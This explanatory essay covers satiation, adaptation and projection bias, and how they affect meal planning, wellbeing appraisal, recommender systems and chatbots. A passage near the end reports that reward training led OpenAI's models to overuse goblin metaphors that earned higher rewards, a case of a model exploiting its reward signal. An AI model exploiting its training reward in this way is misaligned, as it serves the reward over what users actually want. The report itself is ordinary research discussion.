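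The usual model assigns each option a fixed enjoyment and adds it up over every use. Suppose the brother enjoys his first lasagne at 10 and his first plate of fish at 8. Over 100 dinners, this model predicts 1,000 from lasagne every night and 900 from alternating the two, so an optimizer using it would never serve fish. Music recommendation software often relies on a similar assumption. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) points out that developers commonly judge how much someone likes an artist by counting repeated plays, which overlooks satiation.

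### Adding satiation

Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, let enjoyment fall with use and recover with rest. A "bandit" is a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the simplest version of their model, each option has its own stock of satiation, which starts at zero:

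next stock = g × (stock + 1) after a serving, or g × stock after a night without one

enjoyment = base − L × stock

The base is how much he enjoys the option when he is not tired of it. *g*, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that remains at the next dinner, so a low *g* means fast recovery. *L* is how much each unit of stock reduces his enjoyment. The full model also includes random variation.

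Suppose *L* is 4 and *g* is 0.5. On the second night, half a unit of satiation remains from the first lasagne, so the second lasagne is worth 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8. The third is worth 7, the fourth 6.5, and later ones settle near 6. If he alternates instead, lasagne settles at about 8.7 and fish at about 6.7.

| Plan for 100 dinners | Prediction with fixed enjoyment | Total with slow recovery (g = 0.5) | Total with fast recovery (g = 0.1) |
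|---|---|---|---|
| Lasagne every night | 1,000 | 608 | 956 |
| Lasagne and fish in turn | 900 | 770 | 896 |
| Whichever he would enjoy more that night | 1,000 | 766 | 956 |

With slow recovery, the fixed model overestimates the total by 392, and its plan of lasagne every night gives him 162 less than alternating would. With fast recovery, it overestimates the total by only 44, and its plan is the right one because alternating would give him 60 less. With these bases and this *L*, alternating is better than constant lasagne only if *g* is above about 0.24.

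Letting him choose each night works well in both cases. If he recovers slowly, he has lasagne about two nights in three. He loses a few points compared with alternating because he sometimes takes a lasagne that would have been worth more the next day. Leqi and colleagues prove that always choosing the current best option is optimal when all the options have the same base, *g* and *L*. The person then rotates through the options, and nobody needs to know these values.

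When options differ, planning ahead can help, but a limited number of steps may be enough. In Leqi and colleagues' simulation with five options and 30 occasions, finding the best plan took about 27 minutes of computing. Planning no more than 15 steps ahead took under two seconds and did about as well.

People who recover at different speeds need different plans. Suppose half the residents of a care home have a *g* of 0.5 and half have a *g* of 0.1. Constant lasagne gives them 782 on average and alternating gives 833, so a manager who had to serve everyone the same menu should alternate, even though half the residents would be worse off than with constant lasagne. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) makes a similar point about recommender systems, where more novelty may already be harming some users while the overall figures look stable.

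If the residents chose for themselves every evening, they would average 861, almost as much as if the manager knew which of the two menus suited each person. This assumes that they can predict what they will enjoy, but the people who expected a second museum visit to be dull were wrong.

### What a single rating leaves out

A planner can't learn *g* or *L* by asking people to rate things once. The stock is zero at the first serving, so someone who recovers quickly and someone who recovers slowly both rate lasagne 10 and fish 8, although they need opposite plans. Asking a thousand people would estimate the average base more precisely but still wouldn't measure satiation.

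Ratings of repeated servings do contain this information. In the model, each night's loss of enjoyment equals *g* times the previous night's loss, plus *g* × *L*. If he rates three lasagnes in a row 10, 8 and 7, his losses are 0, 2 and 3. The second night's loss gives *g* × *L* = 2. The third gives 3 = 2*g* + 2, so *g* is 0.5 and *L* is 4.

Real ratings also depend on the cooking and on his mood, so the sister would need many more than three of them. Leqi and colleagues propose serving each option many times in a row, estimating the numbers and then planning. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats, so halving it takes four times as many repeats. Testing would take up roughly 22 occasions if there were 100 in total, or 100 if there were 1,000, and he would have to put up with the repetition. The researchers tried the method only in simulations.

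*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that enjoyment is fixed. Online workers read 50 newspaper comics, ten from each of five series, and rated each comic from 1 to 9. Forty workers rotated among the series, while another 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same comics, so if enjoyment were fixed, the order should not have affected the ratings. The rotating group gave higher average ratings to all five series, by 0.05 to 0.57 points, and the difference was statistically clear for three.

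People who read comics every day showed the opposite pattern, rating every series higher when it came in a block. Less frequent readers rated the series 0.6 to 1.5 points higher in rotation. This could mean that imposed variety helps some people and harms others, as in the care home. But each subgroup had only 16 to 23 people, and each person saw only one order, so a few generous raters in one subgroup could have raised its scores for all five series.

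Assuming fixed tastes seems to have done little harm in this study. Four programs that chose comics on that assumption had average totals of 308 to 324 points, compared with 317 for rotation and 319 for people who chose for themselves. The program with the highest total showed the series in turn for a while, then showed only the one with the best average rating, whether or not people tired of it. The harm may have been small partly because errors had little time to build up in a session of less than half an hour.

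### When standards rise

The satiation stock leaves out the reference level, the standard that past experience sets. Baucells and Sarin combine the two. In their model, *x* is how much of something a person gets now, *r* is the reference level and *y* is the satiation level:

enjoyment = v(y + x − r) − v(y)

next r = α × x + (1 − α) × r

next y = γ × (y + x − r)

The equation for *r* is the same one used for the encyclopedia salesman's week. In these equations, α is the speed of adaptation and γ is the share of satiation that remains until the next period. The function *v* turns amounts into enjoyment. In Baucells and Sarin's numerical examples, *v* is the square root of a gain, or −2.25 times the square root of the size of a loss, so losing something hurts more than gaining it pleases.

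Suppose α and γ are both 0.5, and someone who starts with *r* and *y* at zero gets one unit in each of two periods. The first unit is worth 1. The second would be worth 0.71 with adaptation alone or 0.52 with satiation alone, but is worth 0.29 with both. Getting nothing in the second period would be worth −0.71, because the first unit raised the person's reference level.

In the satiation-stock model, someone who skips lasagne for a night loses only the enjoyment of that dinner. In Baucells and Sarin's model, people also suffer when they go without what they are used to, so adding more activities to a rotation may leave them worse off. In their example with three equally enjoyable activities and γ at 0.2, the best plan is to rotate all three if α is 0.01 or less. At 0.05, the best plan is to alternate between two and never start the third, and at 0.1 or more, it is to stick to one.

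Rising standards also affect when improvements should come. Suppose the sister can afford twelve outings for her brother over three months, and he has had none before. This example sets α to 0.5 and ignores satiation.

| Outings in each month | Prediction without adaptation | Total with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 6.00 | 4.41 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 5.86 | 5.02 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 5.86 | 0.69 |

A planner who ignored adaptation would choose four outings a month. She would also rate building up to six outings the same as starting with six and falling to two, although with adaptation the second plan gives the person she is planning for almost nothing overall. By the third month he expects 3.5 outings, so two feel like a loss. The order matters because each outing raises his expectations for the months that follow, and early outings have more months after them.

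Baucells and Sarin show that a rising path is best under fairly general conditions, with a possible exception for the first period. They expect the best path to be less steep when the time available is uncertain, because the person might not be there to enjoy the end of it. There is little reason to delay things that people don't get used to, and they suggest that food, shelter, clothing, sleep and social relationships have a low α. Shelter is a doubtful example, since the TECHO families lost about half of their gain in satisfaction with their houses within months.

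Ignoring the future again reduces enjoyment less than one might expect. In one example, a person chooses between two activities ten times. Choosing the more enjoyable one each time gives a total enjoyment of 3.91, which is 6% below the best possible 4.16 and ranks 88th among the 1,024 possible sequences. Alternating between the two gives 4.12. In the best sequence, the person chooses the less enjoyable activity on the second occasion, getting 0.29 instead of 0.42, because a break from the favourite raises its value on the third occasion from 0.39 to 0.54.

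Choosing the wrong objective can lead to stranger plans. Baucells and Sarin work out how to divide 100 units over ten periods to make the best moment as good as possible. With α at 0.3 and γ at 0.5, the best plan gives the person 26 units, then nothing for several periods so that a craving builds up, and finally 74 at once. The peak is 12, compared with 10 if all 100 units come at the end. An optimizer that judged a holiday by its best moment would have a reason to make the days before that moment miserable.

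### Half-right predictions

People with projection bias usually know that their tastes will change, but they underestimate by how much. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, express this with a formula:

predicted enjoyment = (1 − p) × enjoyment in the future state + p × enjoyment in the present state

A "state" is whatever shapes a person's tastes at the time, such as hunger, satiation or a habit. The prediction is correct if *p* is 0, while a person with a *p* of 1 expects no change, which matches the fixed model for someone who has not yet had any lasagne.

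They describe an experiment in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Among people who were hungry and expected to be hungry when the snack arrived, 78% chose an unhealthy one. Among those who had just eaten and expected to have just eaten when it arrived, 26% did. The share was 42% among hungry people who expected to be full and 56% among full people who expected to be hungry. If we treat these percentages as a rough measure of taste, *p* is about 0.3 for the first of these mixed groups and 0.4 for the second.

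*(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2017) estimates an error of similar size for major events. The German panel used to ask people how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. In the first interview after being widowed, people were 1.24 points less satisfied than they had been several years before, and they expected to still be 0.62 points below that earlier level five years later. They actually returned to it, so they had failed to foresee about half of their recovery.

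The unforeseen share was 56% for disability, 48% for marriage and 33% for unemployment. Newlyweds made the opposite mistake and expected to stay happier than they did, though this result was weaker in some checks. Odermatt and Stutzer found no clear error after separation or divorce. Some of these errors could come from mispredicting events rather than tastes, for example if widowed people underestimated their chances of finding a new partner. But people who remained widowed made errors of a similar size, so unforeseen adaptation probably explains at least part of the gap.

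A planner who foresees only half of the change may still choose well. In the lasagne example with slow recovery, a planner with a *p* of 0.5 expects 804 from constant lasagne and 835 from alternating. Both forecasts are too high, but she correctly chooses alternating, as she would for any *p* below about 0.62.

Baucells and Sarin give another example of a shopper who divides a budget of 100 between something people tire of and something they don't. The best split is 25 on the first and 75 on the second, for a total enjoyment of 18.2. A shopper with a *p* of 0.5 spends 33 on the good she tires of, expects 19.3 and gets 18.1. With a *p* of 1, she spends 50 on it, expects 22.4 and gets 17.0. Even in this extreme case, where her forecast is 5.4 too high, she gets only 1.2 less enjoyment than the best split would give her.

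Small errors can grow when a person keeps acting on them. Loewenstein and colleagues show that someone who underestimates how strong her habits will become tends to spend too much early in life and leave too little for later. As her standard of living rises, she wants to spend more than she had planned, so she saves less than she intended. She also values income more and might decide to retire later. A planner who followed her wishes each year would repeat her mistakes.

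Errors also don't cancel out when a choice is hard to reverse. Suppose the sister is thinking of buying a beach hut for £1,100. It would be worth £10 a day to her brother over 100 days, so she should not buy it. On a sunny day it seems worth £15 a day, and with a *p* of 0.4 she expects it to be worth £12 a day, or £1,200 in total. On a wet day she would undervalue it, but she could come back another day. One sunny visit is enough for her to buy it, and selling it may be difficult.

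### Thirty years

Over decades, the errors can become much larger because small differences in how much of an effect lasts add up. Suppose a policy raises someone's life satisfaction by one point, and an optimizer counts that gain for 30 years. The total is 30 point-years, a point-year being the same as a WELLBY. If the gain fades, the total is roughly:

starting gain × (lasting share × years + fading share × half-life ÷ 0.69)

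The half-life is the time it takes for the fading part to shrink by half. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices. The following totals use that value and count future years as much as the present one.

| What happens to a gain of one point | Point-years over 30 years | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It never fades | 30 | £390,000 |
| It all fades, with a half-life of one year | 1.4 | £19,000 |
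| 40% lasts and the rest fades, with a half-life of one year | 12.9 | £167,000 |

If the whole gain fades, ignoring adaptation makes the policy look about 21 times as valuable as it is. The share of the gain that lasts matters more than how fast the rest fades. In the last case, doubling the half-life to two years would add about 0.9 point-years, while raising the lasting share from 40% to 50% would add about 2.9.

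The share of a gain that lasts can therefore decide which policy is better. Suppose a council can pay for either new kitchens or a weekly lunch club. The kitchens raise satisfaction by 1 point at first, but only 10% of the gain lasts. The lunch club raises it by 0.4 points, and 60% lasts. In both cases the rest fades with a half-life of one year. A survey after one year would find a gain of 0.55 points from the kitchens and 0.32 from the club. Over 30 years, however, the kitchens produce 4.3 point-years of satisfaction and the club produces 7.4. The club's total overtakes the kitchens' after about seven and a half years.

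These numbers are invented, but the pattern may be common. According to a Medical Xpress (2019) report on Odermatt and Stutzer's work, people tend to adapt more easily to material goods than to social circumstances. An optimizer that ignored this would spend too much on material goods such as kitchens.

As with the TECHO houses, two early surveys aren't enough to tell what share of a gain will last. Suppose a gain is one point at the start and 0.7 points a year later. Perhaps 40% of it will last and the rest is fading with a half-life of one year, or perhaps all of it is fading with a half-life of almost two years. Both patterns fit the two surveys exactly, but the first gives 12.9 point-years over 30 years and the second gives 2.8. A third survey in year five would help, since the remaining gain would be 0.42 points in the first case and 0.17 in the second.

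Under the UK guidance, analysts should take account of adaptation and how long effects last. Its example is a gain of 0.2 points over two years, worth £2,600 a year. An analyst who knew only that the gain lasted two years could reasonably count those years, but would need more evidence to count the next 28.

### What the models leave out

The satiation-stock model treats every option as separate, but someone tired of one pizzeria will probably avoid the next one too. Suppose the sister alternates lasagne with cannelloni instead of fish, and her brother also rates his first cannelloni at 8. If each dish makes him as tired of the other as of itself, alternating gives him 508 over 100 dinners, compared with 608 for constant lasagne, because he likes cannelloni less and eating it gives him no rest from lasagne. With these numbers, alternating helps only if less than about 60% of the satiation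 from one dish carries over to the other.

Some things also become more enjoyable with use. Leqi and colleagues say their 2021 model can't represent growing loyalty to a brand. Learning has a similar effect. Baucells and Sarin give the example of a second tennis lesson, which is worth more if the player still remembers the first but also if she has had time to rest. A planner who counted only satiation would space the lessons too far apart, and the player might never get good enough to enjoy a match.

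These equations describe relationships badly. If the brother had five equally likeable friends, the satiation-stock model would have him see them in strict rotation, as it would with dinners. It would ignore the closeness that comes from seeing the same person often, and how the friends felt about the arrangement. A low α can represent that people are slow to get used to having friends, but not what makes one friend different from another.

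None of the models counts meaning separately from enjoyment or life satisfaction. The UK government recommends no standard way to put a money value on changes in how worthwhile people find their lives. Suppose a planner has the brother driven to his mother's grave every Sunday. The visits don't cheer him up, he never tires of them, and his life satisfaction would be the same without them. A planner who relied on any of these models would have no reason to continue the trips.

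## Do real systems that learn from people's choices make these errors?

Recommender systems, which choose what to show people on video, music and shopping sites, sometimes repeat things until people respond less well to them. At least one company reports better results after correcting this. So far, researchers have demonstrated these errors only in clicks, viewing time and ratings over days or weeks. Such systems could plausibly also make people less satisfied over years, but nobody has shown that they do.

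### Where fixed tastes come in

A recommender starts from a record of what each person watched, clicked or rated. In a common design, it gives every person and every item a short list of numbers. To predict a person's response to an item, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Suppose a woman has 0.9 for dance and 0.5 for cookery. A pure dance video scores 0.9 for her and a pure cookery video scores 0.5, so the recommender ranks the dance video higher.

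This calculation doesn't include when she last saw a dance video, so the fiftieth of the evening scores the same as the first. Kumar and Schrater (2016), in *Novelty Learning via Collaborative Proximity Filtering*, pointed out that standard methods therefore treat tastes as nearly fixed. If she starts skipping dance videos, later training will lower her number for dance, and she will see fewer of them. But the lower number means that she likes dance less, when she may only need a week without it. Kumar and Schrater add that bored users often give no feedback before they leave, so the program may have nothing to learn from.

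### Too many similar videos

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CIRS*, looked for signs of satiation in a week of records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. The records covered 34 million views by 7,176 users of videos in 31 categories. They used the share of each video that people watched and the time they spent reading its comments as signs of satisfaction. Both were lower when people had watched more videos from the same category in the past hour, and when less time had passed since their last video from that category.

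This fits the laboratory work on satiation, but the causation could partly run the other way. Someone who watches fifty videos from one category in an hour can't spend much more than a minute on each. People who skip quickly will have seen more similar videos, whether or not the similarity made them skip. Gao and colleagues treat their hypothesis as proved, which is too strong a conclusion for data of this kind.

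Their remedy was to divide a person's estimated interest in a video by a number that grows with recent exposure:

satisfaction = interest / (1 + exposure)

Each earlier video in the session adds to the exposure, and recent or similar ones add more. Suppose a video has an interest of 8 and the viewer saw two fairly similar ones 10 and 20 minutes ago. If these add 0.37 and 0.14, her predicted satisfaction is 8 / (1 + 0.37 + 0.14), or about 5.3. The formula also lets people differ in how easily they tire. But it multiplies the time since each earlier video by how different that video was, and for an exact repeat this product is always zero. A song she has already heard would therefore stay equally tiring for the whole session.

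In tests with simulated users, a recommender built on this formula achieved more total satisfaction than its competitors. The researchers had programmed these users to get bored and leave after too many similar items, so the result shows that the method works if people behave like that.

### Three models of changing tastes

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argued that models of how preferences change should start from effects that psychologists have already found. They wrote equations for three of these effects.

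Under mere exposure, a person's taste moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each video she sees. If that fraction is 0.1, someone whose interest in sport starts at 0 reaches 0.65 after ten pure sports videos, each of which counts as 1. Under conditioning, her taste moves towards a video that is better than she has come to expect and away from one that is worse. Under hedonic adaptation, her taste drifts back to a personal baseline.

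The drift in the third equation doesn't depend on what a person watches, so in this model having too much of something never makes her tire of it. That is an odd way to represent the studies that Curmei and colleagues cite in support. In one, people's happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 within a minute.

Curmei and colleagues then simulated each kind of user with several recommenders. Under mere exposure, a recommender that always showed the item with the highest predicted rating ended up showing one item repeatedly, and the user came to love it. Under conditioning, the user's enthusiasm grew until the videos no longer exceeded her expectations, then collapsed, then grew again for something else. They note that psychologists have not reported such cycles, so the conditioning equation may be wrong. They did not test any of the models on data from real platforms.

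Their most useful result shows that ratings and variety can be misleading measures of a recommender. They designed one that showed only items in the direction the user's tastes had just moved, so that it kept pushing those tastes further. With mere-exposure users, it got higher ratings and more variety than a standard recommender. A company that tracked only those two measures would have preferred it, although it succeeded by changing what people liked.

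### Results from live platforms

Instagram provides the clearest case of a company finding too much repetition and reducing it. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) explains that the company had trained its notification system mainly to get clicks. As a result, people could receive notifications mostly about one friend, or mostly about one type of post. Meta added a penalty for resemblance to recent notifications:

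final score = predicted relevance × (1 − penalty for same author) × (1 − penalty for same type of post), and so on

With penalties of 0.4 and 0.2, another story from the same friend with a relevance of 0.30 would drop to 0.144. A video from a different friend with a relevance of 0.20 would then come first. Meta reports that people received significantly fewer notifications and clicked on a larger share of them. The share may have risen partly because there were fewer notifications, since leaving out weak ones raises the average click rate even if the rest are no more varied. Meta gives no figures and does not report asking users how they felt.

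Kuaishou has also benefited from broadening what people see. *ConAlign* (2026) describes testing, on 10% of the app's traffic, a new method for finding interests that the old training had hidden. People saw a wider range of videos and returned to the app more often, while viewing time rose or stayed about the same. But they may have returned because the videos matched their tastes better, rather than because they had been tired of the old selection.

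Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) also found evidence, in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, that recommenders can miss what people would watch. They studied an intervention on a short-video platform that unexpectedly raised late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, with effects that lasted for weeks after the experiment. They attribute the increase to the system trying content it had been neglecting, which turned out to be popular. The system's error was exploring too little. The increase in use doesn't show whether people were glad to be watching more late at night.

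Personalization can make what people watch more varied. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) used a model of viewers' choices on Netflix to estimate what they would watch under simpler recommendation systems, and found that the current one leads to much more varied viewing. The study cites evidence that variety is correlated with long-term satisfaction, but this may be because satisfied subscribers explore more.

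### The opposite error

A designer who took satiation too seriously could give people more novelty than they want. *Transformers Meet ACT-R* (2024) compared programs that predict music listening sessions. Listeners had already played 72% of the songs in the Last.fm sessions and 89% of those in the Deezer sessions. Programs that modelled these repeats generally predicted better than programs that didn't.

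A small experiment found that people watched for longer when the suggested videos were similar to the one they were watching. Kim and Lee (2026), in *WatchLens*, had 30 students use a video site for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. For two days, the suggestions beside each video came from its own category, and for the other two they came from all five categories. The students typically watched for about 18 minutes per session with similar suggestions, compared with about 12 with varied ones. But they could always find variety by clicking through to a varied home page, and four days is a short time to grow tired of a category.

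*Beyond Centralization* (2026), which covers 53 days, gives similar evidence. People clicked on 65% of standard recommendations and 62% of more varied ones. If people were tiring of the standard ones, clicks on them should have fallen, but they held steady throughout. Users still valued being able to switch on the varied list themselves.

*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* tries to find each person's limit for novelty from past film ratings and music listening. The researchers sorted recommendation lists by how varied they were and checked how often each list contained the item the person chose next. For one method on the music data, this rate fell steadily as variety increased. With other methods, it levelled off or fluctuated. People with short histories seemed to reach their limit earliest.

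This is weak evidence that too much novelty puts people off, because they never saw the lists. A varied list may miss someone's next choice simply because it is a worse guess. The finding about short histories is also doubtful. The researchers placed a person's limit at the first step up in variety that brought no improvement. Chance alone would often put the limit at the very first step, and chance matters most for people with few records. This study therefore doesn't show that recommenders push too much novelty on new users, though it is plausible that they do.

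### Watching without wanting to

The experiments above rely heavily on what people click and how long they watch. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why longer viewing can mean people are worse off. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

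In their model, a person has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each video has some chance of triggering her impulsive side, which makes her go straight to the next one. Otherwise, her reflective side decides whether to keep watching. It gets value from the videos until she has had enough, and after that, further videos only take up her time.

Suppose she gets value from ten videos on average before she has had enough. Each of these is worth 1.5 to her, and the time each video takes is worth 1. On average, a visit goes like this:

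| Chance that a video keeps her watching on impulse | Videos watched | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 90% | 19 | −4 |

As the videos get harder to stop watching, she watches for longer but benefits less from each visit. At 90%, her reflective side would recognize that visits make her worse off, and she would stay away. A company that measured only the length of visits would therefore see what looked like steady improvement until she suddenly quit.

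Longer viewing can also be a good sign. If the company instead kept the chance at 50% and found enough good videos to interest her for twenty on average, she would watch 21 and the visit would be worth 9. The company couldn't tell this improvement from the harmful change by the length of visits alone. So the students' longer sessions with similar videos could mean that they enjoyed the videos more or that they found it harder to stop watching.

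Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that aims to make its users happy, so their argument doesn't depend on greed. But their model is theoretical, and how often users' choices conflict with their happiness on real platforms has to be measured. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day test of a recommender that learned from satisfaction questionnaires as well as behaviour. Viewing time rose, which suggests that the goals of satisfying users and keeping them watching are often compatible, at least over a week.

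### Does anyone mind the hundredth similar answer?

Developers often train the language models behind chatbots on people's ratings of single answers or their choices between two. Someone who rates a metaphor highly may be seeing it for the first time. If the model uses the same metaphor in a hundred answers, each answer could get the same high rating, even though a person who read them all would find the last one tedious.

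Something like this happened at OpenAI. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in more and more of their metaphors. OpenAI had been rewarding answers that suited a "Nerdy" personality, and in 76% of the datasets it checked, answers with those words earned higher rewards than other answers to the same problem. A single goblin could be charming, but the habit spread to answers outside that personality and became hard to miss. OpenAI's usual tests did not reveal it, and the company investigated after users and employees noticed odd habits in the answers. The case shows that training on separate answers can produce repetition that nobody intended, though OpenAI did not measure how much the repetition bothered people.

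Researchers disagree about how repetitive language models are in general. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Different models also gave similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, they mostly compared it to a river or a weaver.

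Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same question are bound to look alike. Even when two answers expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so the shared question doesn't explain all of the sameness. Nobody had compared the models with people answering the same questions. The researchers also found that time was one of the least varied topics they tried, and that changing the instructions made answers more varied. Yet 80.5% of the 750 metaphors about time they collected from 15 newer models mentioned a river.

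Both papers measure how similar answers are, not how tired people get of them. Few people ask for fifty metaphors about time. If a million people each ask for one and are told that time is a river, the culture may become duller without any of them being bored.

Readers often like a language model's writing when they see it once. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), people choosing between a story by a language model and one by a human chose the model's 67% of the time. Some people also seem to want repetition. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined real chat records and found that many users asked for generic stories and returned to the same plots. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), people who ran their own AI agents generally noticed repeated phrases and narrowing topics but differed in how much they valued novelty.

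### Studies that followed users over time

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) provides the best evidence of satiation with a chatbot. For a month, 1,996 people talked to chatbots that the researchers had adjusted to seek a relationship to different degrees. Each person had about 19 conversations and rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was after each one. Chatbots that sought a relationship more strongly were more appealing at first, but people got used to them. The researchers conclude that short-term ratings, like those developers use in training, overestimate how much people will like such a chatbot later. They measured the same kind of mistake the sister made when she judged thirty years by one good week.

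In *PAIR* (2026), people's average rating of how helpful a companion chatbot was rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, while their messages got shorter. Some had learned how to get good answers with fewer words, but one was sharing less because the advice had become repetitive. A company that recorded only message length could not have told these reasons apart. Users of a sleep-advice chatbot in *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (2025) said they lost their initial curiosity and found its recommendations repetitive.

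An assistant that chooses for people may also give them less variety than they would choose themselves. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that AI agents picking films, books and podcasts for 348 people made less varied and less distinctive choices than the people themselves did. This difference may not be an error, because people often choose more variety than they enjoy.

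## Would people be better off if they could not get bored or adapt?

Planning for people's welfare would be much easier if they never tired of anything. Someone could eat lasagne every night and enjoy the sea as much in the tenth year as on the first morning. Whether they would be better off depends on whether boredom is merely unpleasant or also warns them that something is wrong. If it is merely unpleasant, removing it would help. If it is a warning, removing it would help when the warning is false, but not when there is a real problem.

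### Happiness as a measuring instrument

Adaptation may exist because it makes happiness a better guide to what to do. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a tool for ranking options and ask what form of it evolution would favour. Their 2005 draft describes a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. Her happiness has upper and lower limits because her brain is finite. She also can't tell two options apart if she expects nearly the same happiness from them.

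Rayo and Becker prove that, under these limits, the best design makes her as happy as possible when her haul reaches a certain standard and as unhappy as possible when it falls short. If she can perceive fairly small differences, the best standard is close to the average haul from her best available choice.

Suppose one grove yields 12 pieces of fruit a day on average and another yields 10, and luck changes the haul with a standard deviation of 4. Her chance of a happy day depends on her standard:

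| Her standard | Better grove | Worse grove | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pieces | 99.4% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| 12 pieces | 50% | 31% | 19 points |
| 24 pieces | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1 points |

If she can't perceive a difference smaller than 5 points, only the standard of 12 lets her feel which grove is better. A standard of 2 might have suited her during a drought, but once the rains came it would make every choice feel equally good. So her standard has to change with her circumstances.

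The best standard uses whatever helps to predict her haul. If good and bad fortune tend to last, yesterday's haul is the best guide, and she gets used to whatever she had the day before. If her neighbours share the same weather, their hauls help too:

today's standard = own haul yesterday + neighbours' average today − neighbours' average yesterday

Suppose she found 10 pieces yesterday, while her neighbours' average has risen from 20 to 22. Her standard today is 12, which is her own 10 plus the neighbours' gain of 2. The neighbours' earlier lead doesn't raise her standard, so in this model people also get used to living next to someone richer.

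The model implies that her average happiness will be the same however much fruit she finds over the years. That doesn't fit the evidence on unemployment or disability, which can lower life satisfaction for as long as they last. Rayo and Becker also describe an ideal design for ancestral conditions but do not test whether human brains follow it. Even if they are right, adaptation might have helped people have children without making them better off. Burnham and Phelan (2023), in *Biological welfare economics*, stress that natural selection shaped emotions only for reproductive success.

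The model doesn't require the low end of the scale to hurt. A scale from pleasant to wonderful would work as well for ranking the groves as one from misery to joy, provided the distance between the ends was the same. Rayo and Becker consider that happiness far from some neutral level might harm the body, which would be a disadvantage of such a scale.

### Programs that are never satisfied

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used simulations to find out whether adaptation and comparison help a learner. Their programs learned by trial and error to find food on a grid of 7 × 7 squares divided by walls. The food was worth 1 point. Most other squares were worth nothing, but a few cost a point or were hard to leave. Each program learned from a "felt" reward, which could differ from the points it scored:

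felt reward = w₁ × points + w₂ × (points − expected value) + w₃ × (points − aspiration)

The expected value is what the program has learned to expect from an action, so it changes with experience. The aspiration is a level that the researchers chose. They tried 1,330 combinations of the three weights, as well as different aspirations, and recorded how many points the best program of each type collected:

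| | Points only | Expectations only | Aspiration only | Expectations and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| The program lands on a random square after each visit to the food | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| The food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

For example, aspirations help a program find food at the far end of a row of four squares. With an aspiration of 0.95, an empty square counts as −0.95. The program values untried squares at 0, so it keeps moving to the next one until it reaches the food, which counts as 0.05, and stays there. A program that learns only from points gets 0 from every empty square, so it moves back and forth at random.

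Expectations help most when the food moves. After many visits, the program that learns only from points values the food square at up to 100, so it has to return many times without finding food before it searches elsewhere. The program with both expectations and an aspiration values the same square at about 1 and leaves much sooner.

An aspiration alone could also do harm. On a larger grid, where food was harder to reach, one program took three steps to reach food one step away, because eating sent it back to the start, which it had learned to value very negatively. Adding expectations mostly prevented this, because a program with very low expectations for a square gets a positive reward when the square is merely empty.

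Dubey and colleagues treat the felt reward as a rough measure of happiness, and by that measure the most successful programs were usually moderately unhappy. A program with an aspiration of −0.1 would be happy on any empty square and probably never find the food. When programs chose among ten options whose payoffs kept drifting, those with an aspiration that rose at every step scored highest, 34,609 against 32,220 for points alone, but their felt reward kept falling. When the ten options were almost equally good, aspirations made the programs less happy without raising their scores.

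The researchers acknowledge that the settings are simple and that they treat wanting something and liking it as the same thing. Their programs also explore poorly. When the payoffs of ten options stayed fixed, a standard method that tracks how uncertain its estimates are scored 4,876, and the best program with an aspiration scored 4,796. Restlessness may therefore be a simpler substitute for knowing what one has yet to find out.

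The unhappiness itself doesn't help the program learn either. Suppose someone added 5 to every felt reward of the program with only an aspiration, so that empty squares felt like 4.05 and food like 5.05. Each step counts 1% less than the one before, so 5 a step is worth 500 in total. If they also added 500 to the value the program initially gives every action, it would make exactly the same moves and learn just as fast, but it would be happy throughout. A program that also subtracts its expectations would keep less of the added 5 (about 0.45 if w₂ is 0.1), because its expectations would rise too.

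### Getting used to bad things

Losing the ability to adapt to misfortune would hurt people most. If widowed people never recovered the 1.24 points of satisfaction that they lost on average in the German panel, each would lose about 37 point-years over thirty years. Most people with kidney failure or a spinal injury would feel for the rest of their lives as they did in the first weeks.

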